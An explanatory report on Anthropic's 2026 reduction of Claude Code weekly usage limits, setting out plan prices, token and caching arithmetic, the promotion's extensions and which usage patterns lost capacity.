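# Anthropic's 17% cut to Claude Code weekly limits on September 14, 2026

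## How Claude Code subscriptions and usage limits work

On September 14, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, lowered the weekly usage limits of Claude Code, its coding agent, by about 17%. The change applied to Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. According to the announcement, which Reece (2026) reproduced on a blog in late August, a permanent 25% increase over the older standard limit would replace a temporary 50% increase.

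### Why a coding agent uses so many tokens

Claude Code takes an instruction in ordinary language, searches a programmer's project, reads the files that seem relevant, edits them, runs commands such as the project's tests, and uses the results to choose its next step. Programmers run it in a terminal, a code editor, a desktop app or a browser. Anthropic measures the work in tokens, units of text about the size of a short word or part of one. The model reads input tokens and writes output tokens, which include its reasoning.

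Most usage comes from the model rereading the conversation. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* gives the example of asking Claude Code to fix a failing test. The first request to the model contains the standing instructions, the tool definitions and the user's message. The model replies with a tool call to read the test file, so Claude Code adds that file to the conversation and sends the whole conversation again. It does the same after each of the next three steps, which are reading the file under test, making an edit and running the tests, for a total of five requests.

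Suppose, for example, that the first request holds 20,000 tokens and each later step adds 2,000. The five requests then hold 20,000, 22,000, 24,000, 26,000 and 28,000 tokens, so the model processes 120,000 input tokens in total, though no single request exceeds 28,000. Prompt caching reduces the price of this repetition by saving the server's work on text it has just processed. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text, so the 92,000 repeated tokens cost as much as 9,200 new ones, leaving aside a surcharge for writing text into the cache. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing the cost of coding agents, notes that caching lowers the bill but not the number of tokens processed. Subscribers don't see these prices, but the same requests count toward their limits.

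*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the token use of agents and chat. The study ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems, using an open agent framework called OpenHands. On average, an agentic task took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the cost. The exact multiple may not apply to Claude Code, because the study used a different framework and older models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The most expensive of the four runs on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and human experts' ratings of a problem's difficulty only weakly predicted its cost. This makes it hard for a developer to predict how many tasks will fit within a weekly limit.

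Working habits also change the figure. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic tells company administrators that one debugging session can consume more than a day of chat does. Even a short question uses a lot of the allowance at the end of a day-long session, because Claude Code sends the whole conversation to the model with it. If the developer has taken a break of more than an hour, the subscriber's cache has expired and the model has to process it all again. Teams of agents, each with its own copy of the context, use roughly seven times as many tokens as a standard session when they work in planning mode.

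### Plans and prices in September 2026

The free version of Claude does not include Claude Code. Martinez's *Claude Max Plan* listed the individual subscriptions in September 2026 at $20 a month for Pro, $100 for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x. Companies could buy Team seats or an Enterprise contract. The Team figures below are US prices before tax from Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* as it stood after the company revised its plans in October.

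| Plan | Price | Usage included |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 a month | Base allowance |
| Max 5x | $100 a month | 5 times Pro per five-hour session |
| Max 20x | $200 a month | 20 times Pro per five-hour session |
| Team, Standard seat | $25 a month, or $20 with annual billing | 1.25 times Pro per five-hour session |
| Team, Premium seat | $125 a month, or $100 with annual billing | 6.25 times Pro per five-hour session |
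| Enterprise, seat-based | Flat monthly fee per seat, older contracts only | An allowance for each user |
| Enterprise, consumption-based | $20 per seat a month with annual billing, plus all usage | None |

The Max plan multiples apply to each five-hour session. Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* promised 5 or 20 times more usage "per session than Pro". Whether subscribers could expect the same multiples for weekly usage was later disputed. Each member of a Team plan has a separate allowance that colleagues cannot use.

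Enterprise seats come in two kinds. Under the older, seat-based contracts, a company pays a flat fee and each user gets an allowance with limits, much as on a Team plan. Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?* describes the newer, consumption-based model, in which the seat fee buys only access and the company pays for every token at API rates, Anthropic's published prices per million tokens. Licenseware's *Anthropic Split the Enterprise Seat From the Meter* gave the seat fee as $20 a month in August 2026. Consumption-based seats have no weekly limit, so the May increase and September cut did not affect them. Anthropic no longer sells seat-based contracts, and according to its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* existing ones move to the consumption-based model at their next renewal.

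### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

Every plan in the table with an allowance had two caps in September 2026, and chatting with Claude and working in Claude Code both counted toward each cap. How much of the allowance a request uses depends on the model, the length of the conversation, the tools involved and the effort level, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

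According to Anthropic's help page on usage limits, the five-hour period begins with the subscriber's first message. Someone who starts at 9:00 has until 14:00 to use that session's allowance, which then returns in full. The weekly allowance returns at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to each account, regardless of when the subscriber started work. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) describes saving heavy jobs for just after the weekly reset, when a full allowance is available for an agent that may spend two hours on a single project.

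Because the five-hour and weekly limits reset separately, a subscriber can reach one with plenty left on the other. In this report, the standard limit is the weekly limit that applied before May 13, 2026, counted as 100 units. The examples here also assume, only for illustration, that a five-hour session allows 15 units. A developer who starts three agents at 9:00 on Monday and uses 15 units by 11:00 has to stop until 14:00, with 85 units left for the week. A second developer who uses 10 units in each of two sessions a day never reaches the session limit, but uses all 100 weekly units by the end of the fifth day. A new five-hour session on the sixth day doesn't help if the weekly reset is still a day away.

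The September cut lowered the weekly limit, which held back the second developer but not the first, who ran into the session limit on Monday morning. The cut's effect therefore depends on how many subscribers work like the second developer.

### What a blocked subscriber can do

A subscriber who reaches either limit sees a message with the time of the next reset. Switching to a cheaper model does not restore access, because both limits cover all models. It does help someone who has reached one of the separate limits Anthropic sets on particular models. The free option is to wait, which takes less than five hours for the session limit and can take several days for the weekly one. Moving to a larger plan takes effect immediately.

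The remaining option is to buy usage credits, which let a subscriber continue past a limit at standard API rates, on top of the subscription. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, individual subscribers turn credits on in their account settings and buy them in advance. They can also set a monthly spending cap or turn on automatic top-ups. Buying credits does not change either reset time, and the plan covers usage again once the allowance returns.

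Employees on a company plan can use usage credits only after an owner of the company's account enables them, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*. The owner can then cap spending for the whole organization and, in some cases, for individual members. If credits are off, a developer who reaches the weekly limit has to wait for it to reset.

The same work can also cost more once a subscriber is drawing on credits, because Anthropic then keeps their cached conversation for only five minutes by default, instead of the hour it allows while the plan covers the usage. A developer on credits who stops for ten minutes to read a change pays for the model to process the whole conversation again, unless they have changed a setting to keep the one-hour period. Anthropic says Claude Code costs an average of around $13 per developer per active day across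 its enterprise deployments, and less than $30 for 90% of users. Subscribers who exhaust a weekly allowance are probably heavier users than the average enterprise developer.

### How the weekly limit began

Until the summer of 2025, Claude Code subscribers had only the five-hour limit. A week contains 33 full five-hour periods, so someone who ran an agent day and night could use 33 session allowances a week, while someone working office hours might use ten. On July 28, 2025, Anthropic announced that it would add a weekly limit in late August. In posts quoted by Willison (2025), the company said some of Claude Code's biggest fans were running it continuously in the background. It called these uses remarkable and said that it wanted to enable them, but that a few were very costly to support. It said one user on a $200 plan had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage".

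The company also blamed people who broke its rules. In an email to subscribers, posted on the forum Hacker News as Anthropic's *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, it said that account sharing, reselling access and round-the-clock use were all straining capacity for everyone. A subscriber who left an agent running overnight was within the rules but faced the same new cap as a reseller. VentureBeat reported that many developers objected that the limits punished a large group for the conduct of a few.

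The weekly limit took effect on August 28, 2025. In July 2025, Anthropic estimated that it would affect less than 5% of subscribers, based on usage at the time. That forecast gives little idea of how many people were reaching the limit a year later, after both the models and the way people used them had changed.

Anthropic also told subscribers roughly how many hours of work to expect each week. Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* listed the estimates for all three individual plans. The estimates are for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, then the mid-sized and largest Claude models, which newer ones have since replaced. The table does not show what a plan allowed in September 2026.

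| Plan in August 2025 | Sonnet 4, hours per week | Opus 4, hours per week |
|---|---|---|
| Pro ($20) | 40–80 | No estimate listed |
| Max 5x ($100) | 140–280 | 15–35 |
| Max 20x ($200) | 240–480 | 24–40 |

Even then, the figures were imprecise. The top of most ranges is about double the bottom, and Anthropic warned that people with large codebases, or who ran several copies of Claude Code at once, would reach their limits sooner. The upper figure for Max 20x is 480 hours a week, more than the 168 hours in a week, so only someone running several copies at once could have used it all.

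### What Anthropic publishes about the limits

Subscribers complained in 2025 that they could not see how much of their allowance they had used. By 2026, a settings page showed a progress bar for each limit and the next reset, according to Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices*. Anthropic also publishes its plan prices and API rates.

Anthropic does not publish its usage allowances in tokens. In November 2026 the plan comparison on its pricing page still expressed the limits of the larger individual plans as multiples of Pro, with no figure for Pro itself. The company has sometimes given rough equivalents, such as the hours above, or at least 225 short chat messages per five-hour session on Max 5x and 900 on Max 20x. Users can't convert either into an amount of agent work on current models. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust the limits at its discretion to manage capacity.

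Outsiders therefore know the percentage by which the weekly limits fell in September but can only estimate the limits themselves. A subscriber could try to do so by comparing the progress bar with Claude Code's token counts. But Claude Code's breakdown of plan usage is approximate and covers only one machine, so it misses work done on another computer or in the chat app, which counts toward the same limit.

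## The temporary 50% increase and the limit that replaced it

Anthropic announced its 2026 changes to the weekly limit as percentages. If the standard limit is 100 units, Claude Code subscribers had 100 units a week until May 12, 150 from May 13 to September 13, and 125 from September 14. The increase to 150 units was a promotion that Anthropic first scheduled for two months, then extended four times to a total of four months.

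### The five-hour limit doubled first

On May 6, a week before it changed the weekly limit, Anthropic doubled Claude Code's usage limit for each five-hour session. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the change applied to Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. It had no end date, and the company attributed it to new computing capacity, including capacity from the SpaceX deal.

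On the same day, Anthropic stopped reducing Claude Code session limits at busy hours for Pro and Max subscribers. Under the earlier rule, the same work used up more of a five-hour allowance on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time, but weekly limits did not change. When Anthropic introduced the rule, it expected about 7% of users to be affected, according to the statement quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic throttles Claude subscriptions to meet capacity*.

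Neither of the May 6 changes raised the weekly limit. Developers who kept reaching the session limit could now do more in a week, but those who already used their whole weekly allowance could only use it up sooner. If a session allowed 7.5 units before the doubling and 15 after, as in the earlier example, a weekly limit of 100 units covered about 13 full sessions until May 5 and fewer than seven from May 6.

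### The terms of the promotion

A week later Anthropic raised the weekly limit in Claude Code by 50%. Subscribers got the increase automatically, wherever they ran Claude Code. The news digest Claude Code Daily Briefing (2026) reported that the increase would end on July 13 at 6 p.m. Pacific time and that Anthropic had not announced what limits would apply after that.

Anthropic stated on its help page, *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion*, that weekly limits would return to their standard levels when the promotion ended, with no change to anyone's plan or billing. The limit was therefore due to fall by one third, from 150% of the standard level to 100%. Under the terms, the increase had no cash value, and subscribers could not transfer it or combine it with other offers. Subscribers who chose a plan that summer for its larger allowance were promised it only until the end date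 then listed on the page.

### Five end dates, four extensions

That version of the page had already moved the promotion's end date from July 13 to July 19. A version dated July 18, which Anthropic had retitled *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), moved it to August 19, and a later version moved it to August 31. In the August 29 announcement that Reece reproduced, Anthropic kept the 50% increase until the new limit began on September 14, which makes September 13 the last day of the increase. *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %*, an article in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, also gave September 13 as the final day.

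| End date | Days added | Where Anthropic gave the date |
|---|---|---|
| July 13 | – | May announcement |
| July 19 | 6 | Help page |
| August 19 | 31 | Help page dated July 18 |
| August 31 | 12 | August 18 announcement and help page |
| September 13 | 13 | August 29 announcement |

Published counts of the extensions differ. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits* counted four, which matches the table. On August 23, Vonk called the move to August 31 the fourth extension. But that post gives four dates (July 13, July 19, August 19 and August 31), which makes only three extensions, so Vonk may have counted the dates instead of the extensions. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Raise That Is a Cut*, listed four end dates and left out August 19.

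The final 13 days seem to count as a fourth extension, because under the terms in force on August 28, the limit would have dropped to 100 at the end of the month, and Anthropic kept it at 150 instead. One could argue otherwise, since Anthropic announced those days together with the limit that would follow.

Anthropic made several of these decisions shortly before a deadline. The help page with the August 19 date is dated July 18, one day before the promotion was due to end. Anthropic announced the August 31 date on August 18, also one day before the deadline, and the September 13 date two days before the August 31 deadline. According to Vonk, the company said with the August 18 extension that it hoped to make the higher limit permanent, so some subscribers may have expected it to stay. Subscribers had 16 days' notice of the September cut.

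A different promotion ended on July 19, the day the 50% increase had been due to end. Until that night, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5, a Claude model that uses up the limit faster than others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, Pro subscribers and Standard seats on Team plans then had to pay for Fable 5 with usage credits, while Max subscribers and Premium seats kept it as part of their plans.

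paddo argues that the two decisions were connected. On this account Anthropic could not afford to lower the weekly limit in the same month as the dispute over Fable 5, and afterward each extension cost it less than an argument about ending the promotion would have. The dates fit, but paddo offers no other evidence for the motive. Uncertainty about capacity could have produced the same run of short extensions.

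### From 100 to 150 to 125

The September limit kept half of the temporary increase. Anthropic had added 50 units to the standard 100 and took 25 of them away. Those 25 units can be expressed as two different percentages:

- Compared with the standard limit, 125 is 25 units more than 100, and 25/100 is 25%.
- Compared with the promotional limit, 125 is 25 units less than 150, and 25/150 is 16.7%, which Anthropic rounded to 17%.

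After the cut, a developer who had used the full promotional allowance of 150 units every week needed six weeks, at 125 units a week, to do the work that had taken five. Restoring the summer limit would take a 20% increase, from 125 units to 150.

Prices stayed the same, and Le Monde Informatique cautioned that the change was not strictly a price rise. But subscribers who use their full allowance now pay 20% more per unit than they did during the promotion, and 20% less than before May 13. Those who never need more than 125 units a week get the same work for the same money as in the summer.

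The five-hour limit complicates the comparison with the spring. The table below uses the illustrative 15-unit session and leaves out the old reduction at busy hours.

| Period in 2026 | Units per session | Units per week | Full sessions per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until May 5 | 7.5 | 100 | 13.3 |
| May 6 to May 12 | 15 | 100 | 6.7 |
| May 13 to September 13 | 15 | 150 | 10 |
| From September 14 | 15 | 125 | 8.3 |

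The 15 is a made-up figure, but the ratios between the rows hold for any session size. Since September 14, subscribers have had 25% more use per week than in April, but the session limit is twice as large, so they can fill only about five eighths as many sessions. Someone who uses each session to its limit can therefore run out earlier in the week than in April, even after doing more work.

Whether 100 or 150 is the fairer starting point depends on what subscribers could reasonably expect. paddo argues that people adjust to what a product does and ignore end dates, so after four months 150 had become the limit in practice. However, every version of the help page included an end date and a notice that limits would return to standard. A subscriber who had read those terms and planned for 100 units got 25 more than planned.

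That defense is weaker for people who subscribed during the promotion. Nobody on the covered plans had the standard limit between May 13 and September 13, so a developer who joined in June never had the 100 units that Anthropic's 25% increase is measured from. That developer's limit only fell, while someone who had subscribed since the previous winter had a higher limit than they started with, even after the September cut.

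### Which plans the changes covered

The promotion and the September limit applied to the same plans. The table sets each plan's standard limit to 100, so the figures show how each plan's limit changed over time but not how the plans compare with each other.

| Plan or term | May 13 to September 13 | From September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 150 | 125 |
| Max 5x and Max 20x | 150 | 125 |
| Team | 150 | 125 |
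| Enterprise, seat-based | 150 | 125 |
| Enterprise, consumption-based | Not covered | Not covered |
| Free | Not covered | Not covered |
| Subscription prices | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Five-hour limits | Unchanged | No change announced |
| Chat and Claude Cowork limits | Unchanged | No change announced |

The two excluded groups had no weekly Claude Code limit to change. A company whose older, seat-based contract came up for renewal during the summer would have moved from one Enterprise row to the other. Its developers would then have lost the 150 units, the weekly limit itself and the flat fee before September.

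The cut was the same percentage on every covered plan, so the ratios between the plans' limits did not change. Pro and Max 20x subscribers each lost a sixth of their weekly limit, though the absolute loss was larger on Max 20x.

### How an increase for one product fits a shared limit

Anthropic has not explained how it raised the limit for Claude Code alone when chat and Claude Code count toward the same allowance. The promotion's terms left the limits unchanged for chat and for Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work such as reports and spreadsheets. Anthropic ran a similar promotion for Cowork that summer, doubling its five-hour limits from June 5 to August 5 while leaving those of chat and Claude Code unchanged.

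At least two designs would fit the published terms. Anthropic could have counted each Claude Code request at two thirds of its usual weight, so that a limit of 100 units allowed 150 units' worth of requests for someone who used only Claude Code. Or it could have added 50 units that only Claude Code could use. The two designs would work the same for a subscriber who uses only Claude Code, but differently for one who also uses chat.

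A developer who spends 40 of the standard 100 units a week on chat has 60 left for Claude Code. Under the lighter weighting, those 60 became 90 during the promotion and 75 from September 14, when each request would have counted at four fifths of its usual amount. With a separate reserve, the developer had 110 units (60 plus 50) during the promotion and 85 (60 plus 25) afterward.

| Possible design | Left for Claude Code, promotion | Left for Claude Code, September | Change |
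|---|---|---|---|
| Requests count for less | 90 | 75 | −16.7% |
| Units reserved for Claude Code | 110 | 85 | −22.7% |

With a reserve, the percentage cut grows with chat use. A subscriber who spent all 100 standard units on chat would have had 50 left for Claude Code in the summer and 25 from September, a 50% cut. Under the lighter weighting, the same subscriber would have had none left in either period. The cut is 17% for people who use only Claude Code, but for everyone else its size depends on a method Anthropic has not published.

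It is also unclear whether the permanent increase still applies only to Claude Code. Anthropic announced it as a change to the weekly limits "in Claude Code". But *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan*, which Anthropic revised after renaming the plans on October 30, describes one set of limits for both products and does not mention a larger one for Claude Code. Anthropic may have raised the shared limit for all uses by then, or it may have left the difference out of a general help page.

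### No figures in tokens or hours

paddo noted on September 4 that Anthropic had given no figures per plan for the limit due to start ten days later. None seem to have appeared since. ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* (2026), a guide from the makers of a tool that tracks Claude Code usage, still reported in November that the company published no token quota for either the five-hour or the weekly limit.

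Anthropic still has not published the size of Pro's weekly allowance, but it later published a ratio. According to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*, the $100 plan includes five times Pro's usage every week as well as every five hours. For the $200 plan, by then called Ultra, the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported a weekly allowance ten times Pro's in *Anthropic取消Claude Ultra已验证账户5小时限额，周度用量限制仍保留* (2026). The renaming did not change either plan's weekly allowance, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026), so the same ratios probably held in September.

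Anthropic's July 2025 estimates are not enough to work out how many hours the new limit allows. Adding 25% to the Pro estimate gives 50 to 100 hours a week, but that figure applies only to Sonnet 4, which has since been replaced, and assumes that the standard limit did not change between August 2025 and May 2026.

Even a published number of hours would apply to only one model, because Fable models use the weekly limit faster than other Claude models. Two Max subscribers with identical limits can therefore get very different amounts of work from them. Max subscribers can use at most half of their weekly limit on Fable models, so that cap presumably also shrank by 17% in September.

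The progress bars in the settings and the data that Claude Code passes to other software both show the percentage used and the time of the next reset, so subscribers would see a lower limit as a bar that fills faster, not as a smaller number. A session of 15 units would have filled 10% of the weekly bar on September 13 and 12% on September 14.

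## Which ways of using Claude Code lost capacity

The September cut affected only subscribers who had been using more than 83% of the summer's promotional weekly limit. On a scale where the standard limit is 100 units, the promotional limit was 150 and the limit from September 14 is 125. Heavy users of Fable models are an exception, because those models have their own cap. The threshold may also differ for people who use much of their allowance for chat, depending on how Anthropic counts chat usage.

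### Subscribers above and below the threshold

| Weekly use in summer | Share of promotional limit | Possible from September 14 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units | 40% | 60 units | None |
| 135 units | 90% | 125 units | 10 units (7%) |
| 150 units | 100% | 125 units | 25 units (17%) |

The light user's weekly progress bar ends at 48% instead of 40%, so they can ignore the change. The second subscriber loses 10 units, about half a day's work if they spread their usage evenly over seven days.

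The third subscriber used about 21.4 units a day and reached the promotional limit just as the week ended. At the same pace, 125 units last 5 days and 20 hours, leaving the subscriber with none for the last 28 hours before the reset. A developer who uses the same 150 units over five eight-hour days, starting from a Monday morning reset, now runs out about 80 minutes into Friday's work. Someone who wanted more than 150 units was already running out in the summer, and now also loses the full 25 units and runs out earlier in the week.

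A monthly average can hide the loss. Suppose a developer uses 100 units a week for three weeks and 150 in the fourth, before a release. The average is 112.5 units, below the 125-unit threshold, but the developer still loses 25 units in the fourth week because unused allowance does not carry over.

The same is true of averages across a company. On a Team plan with ten identical seats, each allowed 125 units a week, five developers might want 150 units each and the other five 60. Together they want 1,050 of the 1,250 units available. But because members cannot share allowances, the five heavy users lose 125 units between them while their colleagues leave 325 unused. Le Monde Informatique similarly pointed out that teams that had sized their work to the temporary limit have less margin, even if their work still fits within the new one.

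The number of subscribers above 125 units is unknown. Vonk points out that Anthropic never updated its 2025 estimate of the share of subscribers who would reach the weekly limit.

### Larger sessions make the weekly limit bind sooner

Whether a subscriber gets above 125 units also depends on how much usage a five-hour session allows. If a full session uses *f* percent of the standard weekly limit, a weekly limit equal to *L* percent of the standard holds *L/f* full sessions. For example, if *f* is 15, the September limit holds 125/15, or about 8.3, full sessions.

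| Weekly limit | Full sessions if *f* is 15% | Full sessions if *f* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (100) | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Promotional (150) | 10 | 5 |
| September (125) | 8.3 | 4.2 |

Both values of *f* are illustrations. A lawsuit over the Max plans alleges a figure of 15%, but Anthropic has not published one.

A developer who fills one session every working day uses 75 units a week if each session uses 15%, so the cut makes no difference. If each session uses 30%, the same five sessions use 150 units. That developer could just finish the week in the summer but now has to stop early in the fifth session. At 15%, nobody who works in a single five-hour stretch each day can reach the September limit, since even seven full sessions use only 105 units.

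Anthropic doubled *f* for everyone when it doubled the session limit on May 6.

The share of the weekly limit that a full session uses also seems to differ between plans. The $200 plan allows 20 times Pro's usage per session, but only ten times as much per week, according to ratios that Anthropic published later. If those weekly ratios already held in September, a full session on the $200 plan used twice as large a share of the week as one on Pro or the $100 plan. The two columns of the table could then describe two people on different plans, with the $200 subscriber reaching the weekly limit after half as many full sessions.

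### Long agent loops

The number of units a task uses depends heavily on how many steps the agent takes. Claude Code resends the conversation at each step, so, as Le Monde Informatique notes, the model receives the start of the conversation dozens of times in a 40-step task.

In the earlier example of a failing test, the first request held 20,000 tokens and each later one added 2,000. The table shows how this adds up over 40 requests, first in one session and then split across four. It counts cached text at a tenth of the normal input price and leaves out the model's output and the surcharge for writing to the cache.

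| | 5 requests | 40 requests, one session | 40 requests, four sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens processed | 120,000 | 2,360,000 | 1,160,000 |
| Of which new | 28,000 | 98,000 | 152,000 |
| Cost, in new input tokens | 37,200 | 324,200 | 252,800 |

With eight times as many requests, Claude Code processes almost 20 times as many tokens, but caching limits the cost to about nine times as much. Splitting the work into separate sessions saves a further 22%, even if each new session has to process its opening instructions from scratch. Splitting works only if the later steps don't need what the model read in the earlier ones.

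Caching makes rereading cheap, but in a long session it can still be the largest part of the cost. The 40th request in the example rereads 96,000 tokens, which cost as much as 9,600 new ones, and adds 2,000 new tokens. A 400-token reply costs about as much as another 2,000 new input tokens, since Anthropic prices output at roughly five times input. Rereading therefore makes up about 70% of the request's cost.

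What a developer lets into the conversation matters for the same reason. If a test program prints a line for each of 400 passing tests, those lines stay in the conversation and the model rereads them at every remaining step. Claude Code moves outputs above 30,000 characters into a file and keeps only a preview. A vague request such as "The tests are failing" has a similar effect, because the agent searches through files that then stay in the conversation for the rest of the session. Naming the file avoids the search.

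Input usually accounts for most usage, and reasoning is the main exception. According to Anthropic's documentation, reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens per request, and these count as output. At API rates, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost as much as rereading 500,000 tokens from the cache. A developer who leaves the effort level high for routine edits may use more of the allowance on reasoning than on long conversations.

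### Breaks and changes that empty the cache

The discount applies only if a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one. Anthropic's guide to prompt caching lists the actions that break the match. They include switching models (each model has its own cache), turning on fast mode mid-conversation and, in some configurations, connecting a new external tool. Changing the effort level also empties the cache on most models, but not for subscribers using the newest ones, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

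A cache miss adds a lot of usage late in a session. In the example, the 40th request is equivalent to 11,600 new tokens if the cache is intact and 98,000 if it has expired. For subscribers, the cache lasts one hour in the main conversation but only five minutes by default in subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code starts for parts of a task.

Scheduled tasks can trigger cache misses while the developer is away, because each one sends the whole conversation of the session it belongs to. If a developer leaves a 98,000-token session open and schedules a check in it every half hour, the cache never expires, and a day of checks uses about as much capacity as 470,000 new tokens. If the check runs every two hours, there are only 12 checks a day, but the cache expires before each one, so together they use as much as nearly 1.2 million new tokens. These figures ignore the growth of the conversation,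 and Claude Code may shorten an idle one before it gets that far. Anthropic advises running such tasks from a fresh session.

### Subagents and parallel work

A subagent works in its own conversation and returns only its answer. That can save usage when a job produces a lot of text the main session doesn't need, such as a search through a long log. For a small job it adds overhead, because the subagent has to load its own instructions and may reread files the main session already has.

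Agent teams are more likely to push a subscriber over the threshold, because usage grows roughly in proportion to the number of members and how long each one runs. Members use tokens until they exit, including any the subscriber forgets to shut down.

For example, a developer who runs a single agent in ten five-hour sessions a week, using 5 units in each, would use 50 units a week and be unaffected by the September cut. Running three agents side by side for the same hours would use 15 units a session and 150 a week, and the developer would take the largest possible loss. If a session holds 15 units, a developer who ran agents in parallel on only one or two days a week would reach the session limit on those days but leave most of the weekly allowance unused.

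### Costlier models and the Fable cap

All the quantities above also depend on the model used. Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at API rates, according to claudefa.st, and Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $8 and $40. Anthropic does not say how much faster Fable models use up a subscriber's weekly limit than other models do.

Notebookcheck reported in September that Max customers learned from a notice when Fable 5.1 launched that Fable use was capped at half of the weekly limit. The figure was not in the launch announcement or on the pricing page.

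If Anthropic applies the Fable cap to the raised limit, the cap fell from 75 units a week (half of the promotional limit) to 62.5 (half of the September limit). A Max subscriber who used 70 units a week on Fable and 40 on other models therefore lost 7.5 units of Fable use, even though their total of 110 was below the new 125-unit limit. The subscriber could finish the work on another model or buy usage credits to stay on Fable. Pro subscribers had no Fable allowance to lose, because they had been paying for Fable with credits since July.

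### API prices and subscription limits

The cost calculations here use API prices because Anthropic publishes those in detail. According to Anthropic's API documentation, reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price for most models, but a twentieth for Opus 5.5 and a fortieth for Fable 5.1. Writing to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour.

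Much less is known about subscription limits. In explaining why plan usage climbs in long sessions, Anthropic says that Claude Code rereads the history at the cached rate, which suggests that cached text also counts for less toward the limits. Willison (2026) quotes the Claude Code team as saying that a high rate of cache hits helps it offer more generous subscription limits. The team treats a low rate as an incident. But the savings from caching could allow higher limits overall even if individual requests don't count in proportion to their API prices.

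Anthropic has not published how heavily cached text, output or each model counts toward the limits, or said whether the one-hour cache's double price for writing counts against subscribers. At API rates, the input for the 40-request session costs about $3.24 on Fable 5 but only $1.55 on Fable 5.1, where rereading is cheaper (again leaving out the surcharge for writing). If the limits followed API prices, moving to the newer model would have made an allowance last about twice as long in such a session, a much bigger change than the September cut. If they did not, the move might have made no difference. The API calculations are therefore a fair guide to which habits are wasteful, but not to how many units each habit uses for a subscriber.

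### Usage logs

Few subscribers have published measurements, and each available log covers one person. In one user's log, shown in the newsletter prosperinai, a prompt sent 60 minutes after the previous one drew only 10% of its text from the cache. This fits Anthropic's description of the one-hour expiry, but it is a single prompt, and the log does not show what percentage of the weekly limit the cache miss used.

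According to 林 (2026), in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制*, the Canadian firm Maborak Technologies used another subscriber's Claude Code records from October 2026 to discuss how intensive use can bunch into a few periods of work. 林 cautions that one person's log cannot show how long other subscribers could work without a break. Bunching would matter for the cut because someone who works this way could reach the session limit often and still end the week under 125 units. But the records date from after September 14, so they can't show what this subscriber lost.

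Anthropic's own figures cover far more people but measure enterprise spending. The company says its enterprise deployments cost an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month and about $13 per developer per active day, which implies roughly 12 to 19 active days a month. If subscribers work in a similar pattern, many of them go several days a week without using Claude Code, and they would need to use it intensively on the other days to pass 125 units. But a developer whose employer pays for every token has a reason to economize that a subscriber on a flat fee does not.

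Claude Code's usage screen shows subscribers which behaviors, such as long conversations or cache misses, each account for at least 10% of usage on their current machine over the last day or the last seven days.

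## What Anthropic said about the cut

On August 18, 2026, Anthropic said through ClaudeDevs, its developer account on X, that it hoped to make the 50% increase in the weekly limit permanent. On August 29 it said through the same account that it would keep half of the increase.

### August 18: a hope and a warning

On August 18, Anthropic extended the promotion to August 31. In Vonk's paraphrase, the company also said that it hoped to make the higher limit permanent and that strong demand for its models might make capacity tight over the coming weeks. It had said neither with the earlier extensions, and Vonk remarked that the two statements don't usually appear together.

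A subscriber reading the announcement could reasonably have expected the increase either to be permanent or to end. On its help page, Anthropic still called it a "limited-time promotion". Vonk argued that Anthropic has to honor a permanent increase even on its busiest day, while a promotion only has to last until its end date.

Vonk kept the jobs that had to run every week within the standard limit and used the extra allowance for experiments and large refactors that could wait if the limit fell.

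### August 29: a main post and a reply

Eleven days later, Anthropic published a post and a reply beneath it. In the post, it said it was "permanently raising standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%" from September 14. It listed the plans covered and said the current 50% increase would stay in place until then.

The reply began, "Compared to today, this works out to a 17% reduction in weekly limits". In the rest of it, Anthropic said it was working on "exciting changes" that would "make it feel like you're getting more from Claude" and give users "more visibility and control" of their usage. Anthropic gave no details or date, and did not mention the hope it had expressed on August 18 or what had changed since.

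The promise was vague enough that readers interpreted it in different ways. Notebookcheck took it to mean interface changes that would help people track their remaining weekly allowance. In *Anthropic’s “increase” feels like a downgrade with better PR*, claudenews (2026) suspected a new metering scheme that would suit Anthropic better than its customers, but conceded that this might be unfair. paddo objected that with the words "feel like", Anthropic was promising a feeling rather than a number. Anthropic did not announce its changes to the plans until October.

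### No reason for the lower limit

Anthropic did not explain in either post why the limit was going down or why it chose 25%, but two news articles attribute reasons to the company. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, wrote that Anthropic chose the new limits after evaluating how much Claude Code capacity it could sustainably provide. Notebookcheck wrote that Anthropic had said the adjustment was necessary for the platform's long-term stability.

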